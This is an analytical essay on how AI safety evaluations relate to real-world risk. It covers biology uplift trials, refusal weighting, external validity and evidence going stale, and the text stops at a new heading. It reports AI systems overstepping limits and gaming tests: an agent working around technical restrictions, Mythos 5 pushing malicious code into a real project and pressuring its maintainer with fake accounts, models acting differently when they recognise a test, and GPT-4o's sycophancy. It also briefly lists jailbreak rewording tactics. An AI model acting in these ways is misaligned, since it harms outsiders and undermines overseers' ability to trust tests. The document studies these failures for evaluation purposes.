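The failure that most worries developers and governments here is that somebody without scientific training uses an AI model to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators have four main types of test for it, each more realistic and usually slower than the one before.

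| Test | What it measures | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | Whether the model knows facts about biology | Whether it can use them when an experiment goes wrong |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether the model can diagnose a problem that an expert has described | Whether a novice could describe the problem, or notice a wrong answer |
| Expert red-teaming | What a specialist can get out of the model | What a person without the specialist's knowledge could do with it |
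| Randomized laboratory trial | Whether access to the model changes what novices achieve by hand | Whether they could get materials, avoid notice and join the steps together |

For some years developers relied on inexpensive knowledge tests to judge whether their models were dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, describes the reasoning as a simple argument from inability, in which a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The argument was sensible while scores were low. But by September 2024 an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of correcting faulty laboratory instructions that had been published two months earlier, while human experts with internet access scored about 79%.

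Results on troubleshooting questions were similar. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices working with a model got 28%, and recent models on their own got between 55% and 61%. Novices with a model beat the experts but scored only about half as high as the models alone, so much of the models' ability did not carry over to the novices' answers.

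*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a broader test on eight benchmarks that people can complete at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices without one (95% interval: 2.6 to 6.9), but they still did worse than the models alone.

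Expert red-teaming adds judgment about whether a whole plan would work. In biology it is often a trial on paper, in which people write a plan with or without a model and specialists grade it. In a 2026 Anthropic trial of biologists with doctorates, those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable. An earlier trial, from 2024, found little difference between the groups, perhaps partly because the participants used public versions of the models, which kept refusing to help.

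Using experts as stand-ins for novices in a test can overstate or understate how much a model would help a novice. Experts ask good questions and spot bad answers, so they may get far more out of the model than a novice would. But they may also gain less from it, because they already know much of the material.

### The Active Site trial

None of these tests puts anyone in a laboratory. A few studies had done so by 2025, but they had ten or fewer participants or were short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, which took place that summer. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic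 sequence. The virus involved was harmless. The participants were trained only in safety and, for four hours, in the general use of language models.

The organizers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and on the network. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

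The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models either cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

That interval is wide because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed without a model and 40.4% with one. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are detection rates, as defined earlier for AI tests. The trial would have come back negative 64% of the time if the model doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds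 that the model had that effect rather than none by 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. For a tripling, the figure is about 0.28. The headline result is thus fairly good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

Weaker evidence suggests some benefit from the models. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without one (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step but one. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold effect on success at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had committed to in advance.

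Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with a model came to think it was less helpful, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

#### Hands or advice?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill people pick up by practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not change much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, gives reason to doubt this.

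Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a single task, in which participants had to choose the right components before assembling them by hand. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to be the manual assembly. But many of the 56 had requested several components, some right and some wrong. When the researchers read the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% finished the task, compared with 21% of the 56.

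So the models had often given bad advice, which the original measure of "requested the correct materials" did not capture. The 41% may be too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at the physical work. Even so, failures caused by wrong answers are a much less reassuring barrier than failures caused by clumsiness, because developers are always trying to reduce wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly written questions better.

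Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue on other grounds in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this. Its planners had expected the cell task to be hard for beginners, but more than half of those without a model succeeded.

The safest reading of the trial is that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase the number of beginners who could finish this work in eight weeks. Those models are now well over a year old, and two newer ones were released in the last two weeks of the trial.

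### Which way the errors run

A low quiz score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose 95% of the models that could seriously help an attacker would beat the experts on a quiz, and so would 60% of the models that couldn't. Failing to beat the experts then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, so someone who had put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it to about 3%. Beating them has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the 20% only to about 28%.

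A low score on the quiz can be good evidence of safety if the evaluators made a serious effort to bring out what the model knows. A high score leaves the question open, because many models know a lot of biology but would be little help in a laboratory. High scores also become less informative over time. Once nearly every new model beats the experts, a high score is expected whether or not the model is dangerous, and the likelihood ratio falls toward 1.

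The main worry about laboratory trials is instead that a negative result may understate the danger. Real attackers could practice for longer than eight weeks, buy tools that other people have built on top of the model, or wait for a better model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to them. On the other hand, the organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they let participants tackle the steps separately. An attacker would not be given these advantages, which suggests that success in the trial overstates what a novice could do at home. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects on balance.

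The post proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This resembles how statisticians validate a surrogate. After several trials, researchers could see whether novices achieve more with models that score higher on benchmarks, which they can't learn from a single trial. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the $2.9 million spent on one leading biology benchmark. The proposal covers only releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows in March that a model released in January is dangerous, the developer can tighten the safeguards if it hosts the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

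### What developers conclude from their tests

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reviews reports that three developers published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Its o3 model had done well on one of the four biology tests in the report and had matched or beaten human experts on the other three. The report didn't explain how OpenAI got from those results to "on the cusp", or what result would have shown that the model could already give novices that help.

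Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need strong safeguards and that Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was not. It repeatedly said that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but both could still be dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

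The developers stated their argument in places. Anthropic wrote that a model without the skills to solve certain hacking puzzles was unlikely to be of real help in an attack, so failing them was enough to rule out the danger. This inference from a low score is sound if the skills are necessary, but it doesn't show whether a model that passes is dangerous. Anthropic had recognized this a few months earlier, when it said that one biology benchmark had become too easy to rule anything out. Its next report used the same benchmark without repeating the warning.

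The critic is right about the missing step. Without it, readers of the developers' reports couldn't check the judgment that high quiz scores didn't yet mean great danger to the public. That judgment may still have been correct. The Active Site trial used models of the same generation, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and found no large effect on novices.

Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 all three companies strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Researchers quoted by Transformer that January had expected this change. Once a model may be able to do dangerous things, its developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold. Quiz scores are nearly irrelevant to that claim, since the strength of a filter doesn't depend on what the model knows.

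The change is an improvement in one respect, because it is reasonable for a company to add safeguards when its tests are no longer conclusive. The evidence has also improved somewhat, since Anthropic's 2026 trial with biologists compared people who had a model with people who did not. But evaluators still need to explain why a gap between 0.37 and 0.64 on a grading scale should count as tolerable or alarming.

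### Where to put the danger threshold

Developers' safety policies often say that a model needs stronger protection once its abilities reach some threshold. Applying such a policy requires deciding which score corresponds to danger. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about his work with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) describes months of trying to do this. Narrow tasks turned out to be trivial or impossible depending on the details. For example, it's easy to mislead someone who doesn't care about the subject and hard to mislead an expert, and the team didn't know which of them a real attacker would face. Combinations of skills were even harder, because nobody could defend a rule for how much hacking ability is worrying given a model's planning and persuasion abilities.

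His team's partial answer was to work backward from the deployment. They measured how a model did in single, fairly realistic interactions and considered the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use. Suppose a company expects 300,000 interactions in which a model could sabotage a piece of work, and it will accept a 10% chance that even one attempt succeeds during the year. The success rate per interaction then has to be below about one in 2.8 million. Duvenaud acknowledged that this didn't fully solve the problem, and that his team might not be measuring the hard part of an attack, which could be waiting for the right moment.

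Medicine has a version of the same idea, the surrogate threshold effect, which Weir and Taylor describe as the smallest improvement in a surrogate that would justify predicting any improvement in the outcome. Calculating it takes data on both the surrogate and the outcome, usually from several trials.

For biology, the nearest substitute so far is forecasters' opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how likely forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood.

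The 2025 trial found no significant difference, but for the models and conditions tested, it is strong evidence against an effect as large as the fivefold increase that these forecasters link to doubled risk. Five times the internet group's success rate would be about 33%, or about 25 of the 77 people with models. Four succeeded, and the upper end of the interval for the ratio was 2.62. The trial can't exclude a smaller effect.

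Treating the fivefold mark as a safety limit would still be unwise. Before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without a model and 27% with one, and both predictions were well off. Their later estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts, but that agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right. The risk added by a doubling also depends on the starting risk. If the yearly chance of such an outbreak is one in 1,000, doubling it adds only another one in 1,000, but if the chance is one in 50, doubling adds another one in 50, and a government might reasonably act long before a trial reached fivefold.

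METR's post suggests that companies decide in advance which trial results would trigger which safeguards, and build the safeguards before they need them. Deciding in advance at least prevents a company from choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

### How often the dangerous request comes

Most AI harms are more ordinary than a biological attack, and for these a developer can better estimate real harm by accounting for how often people make each kind of request. A model that fails on 2% of very common requests does more damage than one that fails on 20% of requests that nobody makes. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate (one minus the refusal rate) by the category's share of real requests. They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, using refusal rates from a benchmark and request shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

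| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column is the product of the other two. For violence, this is 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, and for sexual content it is 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090. Yu and colleagues print 0.0115 and 0.0012 for these two categories, which doesn't match their own inputs and puts violence first. After correction, sexual content comes first, at almost six times the figure for violence. Their general point still holds, because the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, while the estimated number of unrefused requests differs about 800-fold.

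The weighting changes what a developer would work on. Violence is the weakest category by refusal rate alone, but after weighting by estimated exposure, sexual content is a much bigger source of failures and self-harm accounts for almost none of them.

The calculation also needs a weight for severity. Eleven unrefused requests about self-harm could matter more than 9,000 about sex, because one of the eleven could end in a death. The calculation assumes, too, that the benchmark's prompts are typical of what people ask in each category. If real users hint at what they want while the benchmark's prompts ask directly, the first step uses the wrong failure rate.

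Yu and colleagues account for severity in a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used its platform and 3% used claude-sonnet-5's. That factor of 14 is therefore relevant to a health department deciding which company to call first, but not to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

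They also convert one estimate into a financial cost. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of a benchmark's attempts. If 1% of 3.6 million yearly requests are attempts of this type, 0.2% of the failures lead to legal action, and each action costs $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. Each factor is a rough guess, and if three of them are too low by a factor of three, the true cost is 27 times as high. But because the factors are listed, a lawyer who thinks 0.2% is wrong can correct it and recalculate the cost.

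The method suits harms that come from many people making ordinary requests, but it suits biological misuse badly because a determined person who is refused will try again. If a model refused 97.8% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. Multiplying the 2.2% failure rate by the tiny share of such requests would make the risk look negligible. A company instead needs to estimate the chance that such a person ever gets the help they need, which depends on how many attempts they can make before somebody notices.

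## Whether results hold under conditions of use

Evaluators often test a model without the product around it, although how many attempts somebody gets before anyone notices depends on that product. A result has external validity to the degree that it also holds under conditions of use. This is Cartwright's problem of moving from "it worked there" to "it will work here", where "there" is the test and "here" is the product. For the crisis chatbot, at least six things could differ between the test and the product.

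| What can differ | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Blunt requests that the safety team wrote | Hints, slang, jokes, photographs, other languages |
| Length | One message | Forty messages, or months of daily conversation |
| Tools | None | Web search, memory of earlier conversations |
| Users | Staff, or a program playing a user | People in distress, who react to what they read |
| Surrounding product | A programming interface | A phone app with its own instructions and filters |
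| Model version | The one the team tested in March | Whichever one the company runs today |

A difference between the test and actual use matters only if it changes how often the failure happens. A new app logo is no reason to repeat a test, but a new memory feature might be, because a chatbot that remembers a user's despair from last week may respond differently when the user expresses despair today.

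Besides its warning about programming interfaces, Anthropic cautions evaluators against testing a chatbot to learn about risks in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It also asks evaluators to explain how any simulated users may differ from real ones, and to check the simulation against real usage where they can.

Users are probably the hardest item in the table to reproduce, because they change what they do in response to the system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates first-order effects, such as whether a reply is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, which develop as people come to use and rely on a system. Most benchmarks grade single replies to single messages, so they can measure only first-order effects. The paper proposes pairing red-teaming, which finds failures, with field testing, which shows how common those failures are in regular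 use. A field test of a crisis chatbot, though, exposes real people to the failure, so it makes sense only after other tests suggest that serious harm is unlikely, and with someone watching who can intervene.

### Why a clean result sets no limit elsewhere

Kaur writes Q for the mix of inputs in the test and P for the mix in use. Let h be 1 for an input that leads to harm and 0 for any other. Then E_Q[h] and E_P[h] are the shares of harmful cases in the test and in use. If n inputs drawn from Q lead to no harm, this result puts an upper bound on E_Q[h], but it puts none on E_P[h] without an assumption linking P to Q.

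To see why, suppose that all the harm comes from one kind of input, A. If A is extremely rare in Q, the run will almost certainly be clean, even if A makes up nearly all of P. In the running example, A is the long conversation, which the 1,000 single messages don't include.

Even a small untested share can dominate the answer. Suppose 5% of crisis conversations go past thirty messages, and the company has run 1,000 realistic shorter ones without a failure. The rule of three puts the ceiling for short conversations at 0.3%. But the test is compatible with harm in every long conversation, so the ceiling for all crisis conversations is 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. Running another 10,000 short conversations, all clean, would lower it only to 5.03%. Running 100 long ones, all clean, would lower it to about 0.44%. (The combined ceiling holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%, because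 either of its two parts could be wrong.)

A linking assumption can also limit how much more common any kind of input is in use than in the test. If that ratio is never more than K, the failure rate in use, E_P[h], is at most K times the failure rate in the test, E_Q[h]. With 520 test prompts and no failures, a K of 10 raises the ceiling from 0.57% to 5.7%. If some kind of input occurs in use but not in the test, K is infinite and this method gives no ceiling.

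### How far two benchmarks are from real queries

Kaur then measured how much P and Q differ for two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. She compared both sets with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She turned each text into numbers in two ways, one based on which words it contains and the other using a neural network trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

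The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries by the first method, and 0.19 and 0.055 by the second. They therefore resembled each other 3.1 to 3.5 times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, and on some measures farther. Kaur calls the region they cover narrow and partly redundant, which is a little hard to reconcile with that distance. Her more useful conclusion is that a developer can't treat clean results on the two benchmarks as two measurements of the same real-world population.

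Some of the gap is expected, because most people ask a chatbot about homework or recipes, and a collection of harmful requests should look different. A difference in wording also doesn't prove that failure rates differ. Kaur notes that her sample covers ordinary traffic, so it can't establish how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. They could be very different from everyday use and still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intended. Checking that would require a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one, and thinks building one should come before expanding the existing benchmarks.

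Until then, a developer can at least vary the attacks it has. Published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model behaves across such rewordings, and how much worse it does against families of attack the developer held back.

### An update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

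OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the many checks the company had run on the update. Fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though staff also tested answers about suicide and health. Experienced employees talked to the model. Finally, the company gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

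The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial liked the model. Some employees thought it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process tracked it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the employees' unease and released the model.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

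The user trial was excellent by the standards of the table above, since real people used the real model in the real product. But people tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic update was at least as likely to do well in the trial as a sound one. Suppose 70% of sound updates and 85% of sycophantic ones would win such a trial. A win then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of sycophancy, which makes sycophancy slightly more likely. If experienced testers would feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 3. With numbers like these, the testers' few vague complaints were better evidence about whether the update was sycophantic than the trial result was.

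OpenAI had tried out several changes to training separately, and each had looked beneficial, but those results did not carry over to the combination. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioral issues, such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

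### Longer conversations and longer tasks

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, an article about a lawsuit over the death of a teenage user. OpenAI's example was similar to the drifting crisis chatbot. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

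A test made of single messages would record the hotline referral but nothing later in the conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes intended to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, raise the same difficulty over hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work for very long periods and gave to a limited number of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had not revealed this behavior.

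OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI published no counts, and it cautions that a replayed task doesn't always go wrong in the same way.

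Tests on short tasks can miss a high failure rate on long ones. If a developer runs 500 one-hour tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate per hour. A 40-hour task could then fail up to 1 − 0.994⁴⁰ of the time, or about 21%. The rate could be higher still, because this calculation assumes that the fortieth hour is no riskier than the first, which is doubtful if the model forgets its instructions as the task goes on.

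### Safe on average, but not around school buses

In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared the number of crashes its driverless taxis had over 56.7 million miles with the number expected for human drivers in the same cities. They found that the taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October, after an incident in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. In December Waymo issued a software recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. Austin reported more violations after the update meant to fix the problem, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board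 began its own investigation. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

Both sets of facts can be right. Few trips involve a stopped school bus, so even a serious fault in handling one has little effect on an average over all trips. Crash statistics also leave out illegal passes that don't end in a crash. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips and has 20 injury crashes. Its cars meet a stopped school bus on 200 of those trips and illegally pass it on 50. If one such pass in 1,000 injures a child, the expected number of injury crashes rises from 20 to 20.05, which is too small a change to detect in the total.

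The average is still relevant to a city deciding whether driverless taxis will reduce injuries overall, but it is almost useless to a school district that wants to know how often the cars stop for its buses.

The 19 violations are also limited as evidence, because nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. School transport officials estimate that human drivers in the United States pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, so a fair comparison would count violations per encounter for both. But the cars share their software, so one fault can repeat across the fleet until somebody fixes it. Engineers could test the cars directly and fairly cheaply by staging several hundred encounters with stopped buses, at different angles and in different light. If the cars completed 300 in a row without a violation, that would put the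 ceiling on the violation rate at 1% for encounters like those.

### Telling a model that its target is real

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an advanced Anthropic model, an exercise in breaking into a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

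In its written reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. A comforting explanation would be that it attacked only because it thought the situation was simulated, and that it would have left a real person alone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a program without internet access simulated the responses.

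If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, the added information should have reduced the attack rate, but the model still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions in place. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for the model to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they also added a section forbidding the attack, the model attacked in three of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced attacks, although so small a sample is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

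Many safety tests involve asking a model what it would do, or whether some action is wrong. Mythos 5's answers to such questions were poor evidence of what it did in the middle of a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and behavior in five other models, though for some the gap depended on the wording of the question.

The results also weaken a common reason for dismissing bad behavior in a test, which is that the model knew the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which seems a sensible default. But the results don't settle what the model would do outside a test, because the replays were also simulations, and a model might have discounted the added information for that reason. The researchers also relied heavily on the model's written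 reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behavior.

#### Errors in both directions

AISI also built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never did.

A high rate may overstate the danger if the model has recognized that its surroundings are fake. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. If a model has instead recognized that its conduct is being tested, a low rate may understate the danger. The possibility of such a test came up in only 2% of samples of Mythos 5's reasoning, and much more often with the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues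 therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 30% of real tasks, but it recognizes 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It would misbehave in 3% of test runs, so 20 independent runs would show no misbehavior about 54% of the time. If it never recognized a test, that chance would be less than one in 1,000.

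The two scores of zero also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore score above zero in a setting where those obstacles are smaller.

Where a test starts also affects its result. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one chosen point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Tests of Mythos 5 have produced figures of 21% (nine of 43), 60%, 83% and 100%. These count somewhat different conduct, and the 83% and 100% come from replays that began partway through a run that was already going wrong. None of them is an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary work.

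The original exercise was also unusual because AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. According to AISI, as reported by Cyber Daily, this pushed the models toward more creative and more transgressive attempts. Most real tasks can be finished by legitimate means, but people who use agents for difficult work will sooner or later accidentally assign one that can't.

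### When evidence expires

A result that holds today may not hold after the next update. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in that order, and they attempted to deliver an attack in 0%, 7% and 32% of AISI's scenarios, respectively. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate fell from 60% to 0.3%. A buyer relying on the previous version's score would have been badly wrong in either case.

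Minor updates need attention too. OpenAI expected the April 2025 change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It has since concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. Suppose a tested version has a 2% chance of some failure, and each later update has a 5% chance of introducing it. After five updates without a new test, the chance that the model has the failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95⁵, or about 24%.

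Evidence can also become outdated while the model stays the same. A company may connect its chatbot to new tools or give it a longer memory, which OpenAI found sometimes made sycophancy worse. Users may give an agent more computing power than the evaluators did, and AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes the abilities its tests measure. If a model failed to break into a network with little computing power, that is weak evidence that it would fail for customers who give it much more. People may also start using the model for different things. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, a use it had not been concentrating on.

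Rerunning every test after every change would be wasteful, and rerunning an eight-week laboratory trial each time would be impossible. A developer can keep an old result if it can explain why the change couldn't have affected the failure in question. That is easy to explain for a new payment page but hard for any change to the model's training. It helps if the developer states which changes would invalidate a result when it publishes that result. Otherwise it will decide after the change, when having a product to ship gives it a reason to keep the old result.

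Evidence occasionally loses its value because someone discovers that the test was faulty from the start. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, evaluators told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. According to a commentary in SC Media, the testing company Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single issue in one scenario. The commentary asks whether other customers could find out if their own tests had used the faulty setup. It proposes that every run produce a dated record of the model and its safeguards, the version of the test environment, and the network access in force. With such a record, a buyer could learn within a day whether an old result still counts.

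### Tests that are harsher than reality

Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by testing under worse conditions than those of real use, instead of trying to copy them. A bridge that holds a 60-ton test load will also hold a 40-ton truck, so engineers don't need to imitate the truck. AISI takes this approach when it looks for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report*, it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off.

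The reply depends on an assumption to connect the test to use: the failure is at least as likely in the test as in use or, in Kaur's notation, E_P[h] is no greater than E_Q[h]. If that is true, an upper bound on the failure rate in the test also applies in use, so 300 clean runs under harsh conditions put the failure rate in ordinary use below 1%.

The assumption is safe for bridges because more weight always means more strain. AI systems can be strained in many ways, and a test may be severe in one way and mild in another. OpenAI's blocking safety tests concentrated on malicious users, but GPT-4o's failure appeared with friendly ones. Blunt requests for help with self-harm are more extreme than what most people in crisis write, but they may be easier for the chatbot to handle because the danger is obvious. Extreme scenarios may also be easier for a model to recognize as tests.

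Testing with safeguards turned off is usually a harsher test, but not for every failure. If a filter replaces thoughtful replies with a stock refusal, it causes one of the failures that worry the crisis chatbot's developer, and a test run without the filter would not detect it.

A test can also be so harsh that good and bad systems fail it equally often, which makes its results irrelevant. If a harsh test does distinguish them, only a clean result also applies to ordinary use. A failure proves that the model can fail, and developers should find out why, but the test's failure rate may greatly overstate how often users will see the problem. Mythos 5's attacks on exercises with no apparent solution are an example.

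Evaluators can check the assumption before relying on it. The crisis chatbot's developer could run its reference model, the version it trained to drift, through conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 80 messages with a simulated user who pushes a little harder each time. If failures rise steadily with length and pressure, the longest and hardest conversations can reasonably stand in for the milder ones real users have. If failures peak at 40 messages and then fall, perhaps because the simulated user's distress is obvious by message 80, the developer should test at 40.

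## Evidence that a control works

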